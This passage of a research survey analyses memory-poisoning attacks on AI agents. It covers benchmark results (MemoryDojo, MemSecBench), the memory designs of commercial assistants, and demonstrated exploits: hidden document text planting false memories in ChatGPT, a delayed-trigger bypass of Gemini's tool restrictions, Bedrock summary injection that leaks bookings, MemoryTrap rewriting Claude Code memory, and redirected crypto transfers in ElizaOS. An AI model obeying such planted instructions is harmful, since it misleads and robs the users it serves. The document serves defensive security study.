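Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to measure how often an attack would surface in a stream of ordinary work, which tests that follow each attack with a matching question can't show. They add one payload to a tool result during the agent's first task, then let the agent continue with harmless tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker's objectives include sending a particular email, recommending a particular hotel and transferring a small sum of money.

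The researchers used 31 task sequences of 5 to 60 tasks, each with four attacker objectives, for a total of 124 runs per memory system. They then repeated the runs after loading the memory with a history of harmless conversations, which averaged 48 sessions and about 500 messages. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. Each cell in the table gives the rate without this history, then the rate with it.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poisoned content | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task |
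|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Yang and colleagues write that retrieval fell "by over 30%" for A-MEM and Memora, meaning percentage points. It fell by 32.0 points for A-MEM and 30.2 points for Memora, or 46% and 41% of their original rates.

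The history did little to stop the payload from entering memory, since four of the five systems still stored at least part of it in more than 95% of runs. When A-MEM or Memora retrieved the payload, the agent carried out the attack about 12% of the time with or without the history, so the history didn't make it more sceptical either. This differs from the re-test by Sunil and colleagues, in which correct entries seemed to weaken the false ones even inside the prompt. Their entries concerned the victim, while the conversations in MemoryDojo were unrelated to the attacker's objective and so couldn't contradict it.

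Letta's results changed most, probably because it keeps a block of core memory in the prompt at all times, so anything in this block doesn't need to be retrieved. The payload often reached the block when there was no history. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to the core block and how it summarises new material.

Graphiti had a low retrieval rate for a different reason. It stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how people and things are related, and these can leave out the attacker's instruction. Memora, by contrast, can retrieve a harmless fact and then add the full session linked to it, so a poisoned session can reach the prompt without ranking highly in the search. The rule that fewer than k entries must rank above the poisoned one therefore doesn't hold for systems like Memora.

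Yang and colleagues also measured how often an agent retrieved poisoned entries that it created itself in later tasks. In runs with tasks from a single domain, 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included such entries, rising to 63% when the attacker tuned the payload.

A history of related work might protect an agent more than unrelated conversation does. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such a history by planting tuned payloads halfway through the single-domain runs instead of at the start. The share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0.

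### MemSecBench and the rest of the agent

MemoryDojo compares memory systems inside one kind of agent. MemSecBench, by Chen and colleagues, also varies the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and memory. It runs 310 cases once in each of the 24 combinations of two harnesses, four memory backends and three models. In the table, "native" means the harness's own memory, and each figure is end-to-end success.

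| Harness and model | Native | Mem0 | Mem0 with graph | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.5% |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | 41.3% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 57.1% | 43.5% | 41.0% | 53.5% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.5% | 61.6% | 59.7% | 55.8% |
| Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | 34.8% | 48.7% | 45.8% | 41.0% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 59.4% | 46.8% |

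No memory backend was always the safest. Replacing OpenClaw's native memory with Mem0 reduced the attack's success with all three models, but the same change in Hermes increased it by 14 points with MiniMax-M3. Averaged over the other choices, the attack's success differed by about 4 points across the four backends, about 6 between the two harnesses, and about 18 across the three models.

The gaps between memory systems were much larger in MemoryDojo, and the choice of later tasks is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues write each later task to give the agent a natural opportunity to retrieve the malicious content. The agents stored and recalled it in 76.1% of cases but let it influence their decisions in only 53.7%, so most of the remaining protection came from how the agent used the memory. In MemoryDojo, many later tasks are unrelated to the payload, so differences in retrieval can affect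 the results more.

Memory systems with the same name can behave differently. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes Mem0 as reconciling new facts with old ones, whereas Yang and colleagues used a version that adds new facts. In the first design, a false address for a colleague might replace the true one. In the second, both addresses could remain in memory, and the agent could use either when the user writes to that colleague.

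MemSecBench also measured whether the agent could repair its memory when the user asked. The agent removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did it do this without losing legitimate entries. With A-MEM, the rate of repair without such losses was 88% to 93% under OpenClaw and 21% to 49% under Hermes.

Chen and colleagues say they don't model how an attacker gets access to an account or session. Their 50.3% average therefore applies only after exposure and under conditions that favour recall.

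### Rates per task and per run

In Memora's tests with a history, attacks succeeded in 138 of 2,596 later tasks (5.32%) and affected at least one task in 56 of 124 runs (45.16%), an average of about 2.5 successful attacks per affected run.

If each later task had the same independent probability p of an attack, a run with n later tasks would contain at least one attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5.32% and the benchmark's run lengths, about 59% of runs would contain an attack. The observed share was lower because the attacks were concentrated in fewer than half of the runs, some of which had several.

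Clustering can reverse a comparison between two memory systems. Without a history, the agent carried out the attack in 14.3% of later tasks with Letta and 8.4% with Memora. Letta looks worse by that measure, but at least one attack occurred in 37.9% of runs with Letta and 60.5% with Memora. An attacker who needs a single fraudulent payment would therefore prefer Memora, while one who wants to influence as many tasks as possible would prefer Letta. The rate per run also rises with run length, so a benchmark with longer runs would give a higher figure for the same agent.

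The rate per task depends just as much on which tasks the researchers choose. Without a history, the agent using Memora carried out the attack in 24.0% of later tasks from the payload's own domain and 3.2% of tasks from other domains. Pulipaka and colleagues tested false memories meant to change an assistant's use of tools and found a similar pattern in retrieval. The assistant retrieved them for 94% to 98% of closely related requests and 13% to 18% of distant ones. If one request in ten were closely related and the rest distant, the overall retrieval rate would be about 23%.

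Dong and colleagues, like Sunil and colleagues, asked only questions that named the victim, so their rates estimate the risk to a clinician who is already asking about patient A. MemoryDojo's rate per task averages over everything the agent does after the attack. MINJA's 31.1% with 100 harmless queries and Memora's 5.32% are therefore not evidence that MINJA is the more dangerous attack. To compare them, we would need to know how often users make the relevant request, which none of these experiments measures.

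## What documentation and code show about deployed memory

Researchers can give a test agent one memory shared by all its users, or have it save every message it reads. In a commercial assistant, the provider sets the memory rules and usually describes them on its help pages. Those pages are good evidence of who is supposed to be able to add to memory, but weaker evidence of whether the model will accept a false entry. Providers also revise the pages often.

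### Personal memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, surveyed how ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 keep users' memories apart. They report that ChatGPT and Claude tie each user's memories to their account and hide them from other users.

The providers' own pages largely support this. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, users can't share their memories with anyone else, even colleagues in the same workspace. For Claude, Gao and colleagues cite only the front page of Anthropic's privacy site. A more specific Anthropic page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, states that users can read, edit and delete their own memories, and that the owners of an organisation's account can't view or edit them.

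Under these rules, an attacker who runs MINJA from their own account poisons only that account's memory. Gemini and Microsoft Copilot may have different rules.

Gao and colleagues also showed that separate memories don't stop attacks that arrive through content. Their attacker runs a tool, such as a weather service, that the victim's agent calls. The attacker uses the tool's replies to instruct the agent to send back the victim's stored memories, and can also plant a note in the victim's memory that restarts the theft later. The researchers tested this on agents they had set up on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. When the victim's later requests all came in new sessions, the attacker obtained 34.0% of the stored records on Dify and 29.5% on Coze. These figures measure how many records were stolen, not how often the agent saved the planted note.

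Users could also carry a false entry planted in a personal account into their work by merging accounts or importing memories. Someone who merges a personal ChatGPT account into a Business workspace brings all their memories along, and OpenAI says they can't undo the merger. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants.

### What the assistants save

The experiments with content access usually assume that an attacker's claim can do lasting harm only after the agent writes it into memory. With ChatGPT, an attack may not always need that step. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use to personalise answers, depending on the user's plan and region. If an email with a false address for a colleague stays in a connected inbox, ChatGPT might find the address there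 later without having saved it.

ChatGPT also saves memories when the user asks or when it judges a detail useful. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT tells the user when it saves or updates one. This is weaker than asking for approval, because the entry already exists when the user sees the notice. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also used a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to compile memories from many past chats. OpenAI describes the notice only for saved memories, so a user might not get one when this process picks up a false claim.

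Claude keeps its memories as short files, one per topic, and updates them during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a notice for sensitive topics such as health, which Claude saves only if the user has opted in. Neither company's memory page describes asking the user to approve an ordinary entry before it takes effect, so the experiments that left out this step seem realistic for these two assistants.

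Anthropic's privacy rules might block some attacks by accident. Claude never saves financial account numbers, even if the user asks, so it should refuse to remember a false bank account for paying invoices. It also excludes health topics by default, which might stop it from saving the harmful medical advice that Wang and colleagues planted in their tests, at least when the attacker presents it as a fact about the user's health. But a colleague's email address isn't on Anthropic's list of excluded information, so the rules may not stop an attacker from planting a false one.

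Anthropic has also designed Claude to save nothing from a chat once it has used a person's linked financial accounts there. This rule resembles a security defence. A similar rule for chats in which Claude has read email from strangers would block many content-access attacks, but it would also stop Claude from remembering useful things from the inbox.

Claude Cowork, which carries out tasks for the user, shares its memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud. A false entry saved in a chat could therefore affect a document that Cowork writes weeks later. Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use this memory.

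The number of people an attacker could reach depends partly on whether memory is on by default. Anthropic turns it on by default for individual plans and for most organisations created from 31 October 2026. Members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves.

### Finding and removing a false entry

Both assistants let users inspect their memories, but ChatGPT's view is less complete. OpenAI says the memory summary is high-level and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, which can include a past chat or a connected email. This could help a user trace a false address to the message it came from, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

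Removing a false entry from ChatGPT can take several steps. If ChatGPT saved a false address after reading an email, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, because deleting one doesn't delete the other. The email may still be in the connected inbox. Asking ChatGPT not to mention the address again leaves all three in place. Turning memory off and on again may not help either, since ChatGPT can build new memories from the old chats.

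Claude's list of topics is easier to check because, according to Anthropic, it contains everything Claude has saved to memory. A correction to one topic applies to all later conversations. But deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories Claude took from it, so a user who deletes a suspicious conversation could still have a false entry from it.

Organisations can make recovery easier or harder. When the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns memory off, OpenAI deletes the members' saved memories. When an owner turns off Claude's memory, the entries remain, the members can't view or delete them, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. Anthropic also doesn't log individual members' memory edits, which could make it harder for an employer to work out when a false entry appeared.

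### MINJA's claim about ChatGPT

MINJA depends on memory shared between users, and its only commercial example is ChatGPT. Dong and colleagues write that ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets all users "share their saved memories", and cite OpenAI's help page on memory.

The setting concerns model training. OpenAI says that when it is on, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. The words "for everyone" refer to the improved models, which everyone gets to use. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the memory and training controls are separate. The memory page may have changed since Dong and colleagues read it, but OpenAI's original announcement of the memory feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, already described the use of memories in the same way.

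OpenAI turns the setting on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. If the setting pooled saved memories across users, ChatGPT could give one user details that strangers had asked it to remember. That would contradict OpenAI's statement that memories belong to individual accounts.

An attacker might still try to influence a future model by getting false text into its training data, but this would work only if OpenAI trained on the text and then released the resulting model. A record planted by MINJA can take effect within minutes, so MINJA's success rates don't measure how well poisoning through training would work.

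Dong and colleagues appear to make a similar mistake about feedback. They describe an agent that uses the user's feedback to decide whether to store a record, and name ChatGPT as one product that does this. OpenAI says it may use the whole conversation for training when a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, but its memory page doesn't list such feedback as a condition for saving a memory.

The paper's other support for shared memory is five research papers and a blog post about storing chat history with a product called Zep. MINJA is still good evidence about agents that pool their users' records, but ChatGPT's personal memory doesn't pool records across users.

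### Workplace products with shared memory

Some products that Dong and colleagues don't mention are better examples of shared memory. One is Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack and is in public beta. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, Claude Tag's memory belongs to the channel rather than to individual users. What Claude learns in public channels is shared across the whole workspace, while each private channel has its own store.

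Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can add to, read and correct the channel's memory by talking to Claude. A dishonest employee could tell Claude in a public channel that a colleague's address has changed. If Claude saved the claim, it might repeat it when somebody in another public channel asked for the address. The attacker would need only ordinary membership of the channel, and the attack would be very close to the workplace scenario that Wang and colleagues describe.

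MINJA's long series of shortened prompts may be unnecessary here, because users can ask Claude directly to remember a fact. But the attacker would have to make the claim where colleagues could see it, and any of them could correct it. The attacker couldn't easily avoid this by messaging Claude one-to-one, because Claude keeps separate notes for each such conversation.

A false entry can also persist after a public channel becomes private, because the notes Claude has already shared with the workspace stay there until an owner deletes them. Owners can delete memory files through the admin settings, and members can ask Claude in the channel to forget an entry.

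OpenAI's workspace agents, which organisations build for repeated tasks, use both separate and shared memory. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that an agent has a separate memory for each user when it runs in ChatGPT, but one memory per channel when it runs in Slack. The agent's ChatGPT and Slack memories are kept apart. The same agent could therefore be vulnerable in Slack, but not in ChatGPT, to the kind of attacker MINJA assumes.

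Poisoning a Slack agent's memory could also let an attacker use permissions he doesn't have. Slack can't pause a task for each user to log in to the necessary apps, so the agent generally uses its own connections or ones its builder set up. An employee who can't edit a customer database might plant a false instruction that later leads the agent to edit it. But if the employee could ask the agent to make the change, poisoning its memory would mainly delay the change and make somebody else appear responsible.

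By default, a person has to approve actions that change something in a connected app. The builder can change this rule, so whether a poisoned memory can lead to an action without approval depends on how the organisation has set up the agent. OpenAI doesn't say whether saving a memory needs approval. It logs each time the agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, and nearly all events reach the log within 30 minutes. The log would help an investigator, but events would probably appear in it too late to prevent an action that the agent takes immediately.

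Workplace agents can also combine shared memory with outside content, which few of the experiments do. An agent in a Slack channel may read connected apps, and if it saves a false claim from a supplier's document, that claim could affect everyone in the channel. The attacker would then need neither an account nor a separate document for each victim. OpenAI's overview doesn't describe how the agent decides what to save, so it's unclear how likely this is.

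### Shared projects in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can also share context through projects, which group related chats, files and instructions. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can draw on everything in a shared project, including other members' chats, but doesn't use any member's personal memories or chats from outside the project.

A ChatGPT project can have up to 5 collaborators on a free account and up to 100 on Pro and workplace plans. The owner of a personal project can let any logged-in ChatGPT user join with a link. If that link spread beyond the intended group, a stranger could join and add chats. In workplace accounts, the organisation may limit invitations to its own members.

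An attacker's options depend on their permissions. A member with chat access can hold conversations that ChatGPT may later use to answer other members. A member with edit access can also change the project's files and instructions. Those instructions apply to chats throughout the project, so the attacker wouldn't need to trick ChatGPT into saving anything. Edit access is close to store access, but the attacker gets it through an ordinary invitation.

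A false claim in a shared project might be hard to find because ChatGPT provides no list of project memories. Members can see one another's chats and who started them, but in a busy project they would have to read many chats to find the claim. OpenAI says members can delete the chats they own, so if the claim is in the attacker's chat, a victim may have to ask the project's owner for help.

None of the experiments described so far tested a shared ChatGPT project or Claude Tag. Both have the shared memory that MINJA requires, but MINJA's success rates may not apply to them. MINJA's agents stored worked examples with reasoning that the model would copy, whereas ChatGPT projects hold conversations and Claude Tag holds notes.

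The hospital in MINJA's main example looks less like a typical customer of these products. OpenAI disables its newer memory system by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Administrators can make it available, but OpenAI tells them that staff should not enter protected health information while using it. A hospital could still choose to build its own agent with a shared memory of questions about patients.

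### Memory that developers configure

Developers who build on a memory service make many of these choices themselves. Gao and colleagues explain that Mem0 can label memories by user, agent, session and application. It stores all users' entries in the same physical databases and separates them with filters. A search with one user's identifier never returns another user's memories.

The filter works only if the application supplies the right identifier. If a shop's customer-service agent stores each customer's memories under that customer's identifier, a false claim by one customer stays in that customer's memory. But if the developer stores lessons from all conversations under the agent's identifier, so that the agent can reuse solutions, any customer might be able to influence the answers others get.

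A programming mistake could have a similar effect. If the application accepted a user identifier from the customer's browser without checking it, an attacker could send another person's identifier and add false entries to that person's memory. This would be an ordinary access-control flaw and would probably let the attacker read the victim's memories as well. An outsider who knows that an agent uses Mem0 therefore can't tell from that alone whether its users share memory.

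An agent that runs on a user's own computer may store its memory in an ordinary file, as OpenClaw does. Other software running under the same user account can usually change that file too, unless the user or the operating system restricts access.

An attacker with access to the memory store is therefore easier to imagine for a local agent than for a hosted assistant, because a malicious program on the user's computer wouldn't need a provider's database password. But like MemoryGraft's script, such a program could often steal the user's data without poisoning the agent's memory.

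Storing memory in files can also give other people write access to it. If a team keeps an agent's instructions in a shared code project, anyone whose changes the team accepts could alter what the agent reads. How realistic this attack is depends on who can propose changes and how carefully the team reviews them.

### What attackers can learn about retrieval

AgentPoison's attacker knows the internals of the embedding model. Anyone can read an open-source framework's code to find its default embedding model, although an operator may have replaced it. Dong and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for two of their agents. Anyone can download that model, so an attacker who guessed it correctly would have white-box access. Their third agent used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can query but can't examine, so a correct guess would give only black-box access.

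Documentation for hosted assistants gives less detail. OpenAI says on its memory page that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve an answer, but doesn't name an embedding model. Anthropic says that Claude searches past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant text and adding it to the model's prompt. These descriptions don't give an attacker enough information to compute a trigger as AgentPoison does.

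Some attacks need less precise knowledge. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the agent's internals. In one test, this attacker obtained between 69.5% and 76.5% of the stored records with each of three public embedding models.

An attacker can also test documents on his own account. Claude would show him the exact wording it had saved from a document, and ChatGPT might list the sources behind an answer. He could keep revising the document until the false claim was saved. Pulipaka and colleagues' assumption that attackers can practise on a similar system is therefore reasonable for these products, even though the attacker can't see the victim's memory.

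### Access by type of product

The table shows how an attacker at each access level might influence another person's agent. "Documented" means the sources discussed above describe the route or rule it out. "Configuration" means whether the route is available depends on choices by the developer, organisation or user, and "unknown" means those sources don't establish whether it is available.

| Product | Store access | User access | Content access | Link access |
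|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal memory | Unknown for outsiders; the user can edit entries | Documented: no route from another account | Documented: connected apps can supply context | Unknown |
| Claude, personal memory | Unknown for outsiders; the user can edit entries | Documented: no route from another account | Documented: Pulipaka and colleagues planted entries through documents | Unknown |
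| ChatGPT, shared project | Documented: members with edit access can change instructions and files | Documented: ChatGPT can use other members' chats | Configuration: depends on the files that members add | Unknown |
| ChatGPT workspace agent in Slack | Unknown | Documented: one memory per channel | Configuration: depends on connected apps; what the agent saves is unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Unknown for adding entries; owners can delete files | Documented: members can save entries for others | Unknown | Unknown |
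| Custom agent using Mem0, such as a customer-service agent | Configuration: depends on who can write to the database | Configuration: depends on the identifiers | Configuration: depends on what the application saves | Configuration: depends on the application's interface |
| Local agent with file memory, such as OpenClaw | Configuration: depends on who and what can edit the file | Configuration: depends on who can message the agent | Configuration: depends on what the agent reads and saves | Unknown |

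## Attacks demonstrated on products and attempts seen in use

Security researchers have tried to plant false entries in the memories of several products, and Microsoft has counted attempts by companies that weren't doing research. A demonstration by researchers can show that an attack works, but not that anyone else would try it. The companies' attempts are evidence of a motive, even if they fail.

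### False memories in ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. His first account, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (May 2024), describes attacks through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The attacker needed only content access, but the user had to do something ordinary, such as asking ChatGPT about the document.

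In the document test, ChatGPT turned each of the attacker's bullet points into a separate memory and used these memories in a later chat. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, so an attentive user could have noticed the change.

The web page was harder to use for an attack because ChatGPT read it but at first refused to call its memory tool. Rehberger got past this a few times by asking for an image along with the memory change. His follow-up post on Embrace The Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, reported pages that added or deleted memories nearly every time, but gave no number of trials. He concluded that OpenAI was relying on the model to recognise bad requests and that no firm rule stopped it from using the tool after reading outside content.

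OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack corrupts information that ChatGPT will use in all the user's later conversations.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which he later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The victim used ChatGPT's macOS app to open a malicious page or document. This planted a memory with instructions to load an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the victim's messages in the image's address. ChatGPT included the memory in every new chat, so the attacker kept receiving the victim's conversations.

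Memory made an existing leak much worse because the attacker no longer had to repeat the injection for each new chat. Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023, and OpenAI had partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the macOS app still had the flaw.

OpenAI fixed the macOS leak in September 2024. According to Rehberger, websites and documents could still write to memory afterwards.

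The security company Tenable later found another route. By then, ChatGPT was using a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how an attacker could get SearchGPT to pass instructions to ChatGPT in its output. The attacker could put the text in a comment under a popular article and wait for somebody to ask ChatGPT to summarize the article, which takes less access than running a website. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a solution when the advisory came out.

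OpenAI has closed the route completely in at least one mode. According to a help page Willison quotes, ChatGPT's browser agent can't read or write the user's memories. The document route seems to remain open elsewhere, since ChatGPT still saved false memories from documents in the 2026 tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

### Gemini and the delayed request

Google's Gemini generally won't call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing an untrusted document. Rehberger got past this protection by delaying the request, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025).

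The user uploads a document and asks Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with a particular word, and then an offer to tell the user more. If the user replies with that word, Gemini follows the instruction as if the user had given it. In the demonstration, Gemini saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old, and repeated the age when asked.

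MPBench includes commands that wait for the user to agree. They work much like Rehberger's attack, except that a refusal could also trigger his, because "no" was one of the trigger words.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Rehberger accepted that the attack resembles phishing, but he thought it would be fairly easy to get a user to continue a conversation. The low impact rating is more reasonable if the attacker plants a false age than if the attacker plants a false address for a colleague. Gemini also shows a notice with a link to the saved information, so the user has a chance to remove a false entry.

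Google told Rehberger that the product team might still fix the problem. He promised to update his post if it did, but the post doesn't mention a fix.

Techzine reports that Google limited related attacks by restricting how Gemini displays links, which attackers had used to send data out. Google took no further steps against delayed requests because it knew of no remaining way to steal the data. That reasoning doesn't cover false information, which can mislead the user even if no data leaves the account.

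Nassi, Cohen and Yair argue that people often underestimate such attacks. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of threat.

### Amazon Bedrock and the end-of-session summary

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel chatbot that it had built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service developers use to build their own assistants. The chatbot, described in Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, could book trips and read web pages, and it had a separate memory for each user.

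In Unit 42's demonstration, the attacker had no access to the chatbot but persuaded the victim to give it a link. The linked page contained hidden text, which had no visible effect during the conversation. When the session ended, Bedrock used a model to summarise it, and the model's input included the page. Unit 42 had formatted the hidden text to look like part of the summarising instructions, so the model copied the attacker's request into the summary.

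Bedrock adds these summaries to the agent's instructions in later sessions, so the attack didn't depend on a search retrieving the entry. When the victim booked another trip several days later, the chatbot sent the booking details to the attacker by requesting a web address that contained them. Developers can have Bedrock keep memories for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 wrote that the attack was not a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon said developers could easily prevent it by turning on Guardrails, a filtering feature, with its prompt-attack policy. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so the realism of their test depends on how many developers do the same.

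They also recommend Bedrock's standard pre-processing step, which checks whether the user's input is safe. That check might not stop this attack, because the user only made a harmless request to read a page.

In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon platform for running agents, created roles with overly broad access permissions. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, an agent with these permissions could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same AWS account. An attacker who had taken over one such agent would therefore have write access close to what Karamchandani and colleagues assume for a shared store. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

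### MemoryTrap and the package that rewrites memory

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and keeps notes in files called MEMORY.md. Cisco researchers found that the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. They used this to build an attack called MemoryTrap, which they had made public by April 2026.

The attacker starts with a malicious software project. The user asks Claude to set it up, and Claude offers to install the packages the project needs. Once the user approves, one of the packages runs the attacker's script, which overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. The script also sets up a command that runs before each of the user's prompts, and it turns the memory feature back on if the user has disabled it.

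In Cisco's first test, a planted memory made Claude begin each answer with a chosen phrase. In the second, the researchers asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives access to a software service. Claude advised putting it in the project's source code, where other people could find it, and gave no warning.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the Cisco researchers, emphasises how ordinary this workflow is. Developers do install unfamiliar packages all the time, but here the attacker's code ends up with access to the memory store, as in MemoryGraft.

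Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, and that scripts running under that account may change settings and memories. It also considers users responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, since a malicious script could probably do serious harm without changing the agent's memory.

Anthropic nevertheless removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem because the model no longer gives memories the same authority. The change doesn't stop a script from editing the files, and the command that runs before each prompt is a separate way to influence Claude.

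Cisco researcher Idan Habler warned in a Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, that one poisoned memory can spread to other users. Cisco's published tests, however, showed the attack persisting across one user's projects and sessions. The attack would need a further step to reach a colleague, such as the user sharing the insecure code.

### ElizaOS through chat and through the database

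In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They report that bots built with it manage more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps one conversation history across users and platforms, so an ordinary user's messages can affect other users.

In the chat attack, the attacker sent the agent a message on Discord. The message contained an invented conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ended with a normal question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer some ether, a cryptocurrency, the agent sent it to the attacker's address.

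This attack needs only user access. It's a better practical example of MINJA's assumptions than ChatGPT because the software shares memory between users. The attack also requires the operator to let strangers talk to an agent that controls a wallet, which is risky even without memory.

The chat attack moved currency only on a test network, where it has no real value. In another test, Patlan and colleagues got the agent to send real ether by asking for a transfer in a reply on X, without using the agent's memory. Labelling replies as untrusted data stopped that simpler attack but not the attacks that used the agent's history. According to the researchers, a model is less likely to treat a transfer as suspicious if it resembles one the model appears to have made before.

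The other memory attack required access to the agent's database. Patlan and colleagues inserted an instruction to redirect all future transfers, and an agent for the Cosmos blockchain network then sent test currency to the wrong address. They acknowledge this access is harder to get but argue it is feasible because many ElizaOS bots use online storage.

ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model. An intruder who could edit the memory but not reach the keys would therefore gain something from poisoning that the intrusion alone didn't provide.

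Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark that puts false history directly into the model's prompt. The attack succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model they tested, while ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark skips the writing and retrieval steps, so the 55.1% does not estimate how often the Discord attack would succeed.

### How vendors responded

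The table compares the access each demonstration required with the vendor's response. "Unknown" means that the accounts discussed here don't establish the response.

| Demonstration | Access | What the user did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, false memories | Content | Asked about a document or image, or had ChatGPT open a page | OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue |
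| ChatGPT for macOS, stolen chats | Content | Had ChatGPT read a malicious page or document | OpenAI fixed the leak, but outside content could still write memories |
| Gemini | Content | Uploaded a document, then replied | Google rated likelihood and impact low; Rehberger's post records no fix |
| Bedrock Agents | Content | Gave the chatbot a link | Amazon recommended existing protections |
| Claude Code | Content, then store access through a script | Approved the installation of a package | Anthropic held users responsible for packages, but removed memories from the system prompt |
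| ElizaOS, chat | User, with shared memory | Asked for a transfer | Unknown |
| ElizaOS, database | Store | Asked for a transfer | Unknown |

In both of Rehberger's ChatGPT reports, outside content wrote to memory, but OpenAI fixed only the problem in the second, probably because that attack also sent the user's data to a stranger. A vendor's decision to fix an attack is therefore better evidence of the harm a researcher demonstrated than of how easily an attacker could write to memory.

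The fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic limited what a poisoned memory could do but didn't prevent every unwanted write. An attacker who only wants the assistant to rely on false information could still benefit from the writes that get through.

None of these demonstrations gives a success rate for typical users, because the researchers played both attacker and victim.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

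In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to plant favourable entries about themselves in the memory of people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

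A typical company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button linked to an AI assistant, with a prompt written into the web address. The prompt contained the summary request the user would expect, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included full marketing copy. The researchers found similar links in emails.

This is link access, because the company's text reaches the assistant as the user's own prompt. Piet and colleagues' rule of storing only the user's own messages would therefore not help. In the attacks by Rehberger and Unit 42, the text instead arrived in a document or web page, which a cautious assistant can mark as untrusted.

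The user must click the link and may also have to submit the prompt. Microsoft's report describes the prompts both as filling the input box and as running automatically. If an assistant only fills the box, the user could notice the extra request before submitting it, though someone who wants a quick summary might not read that far.

Microsoft lists URLs of this kind for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The route is therefore relevant to the personal assistants whose documentation left link access unclear, but the list doesn't show that each one would save the entry.

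### What Microsoft counted

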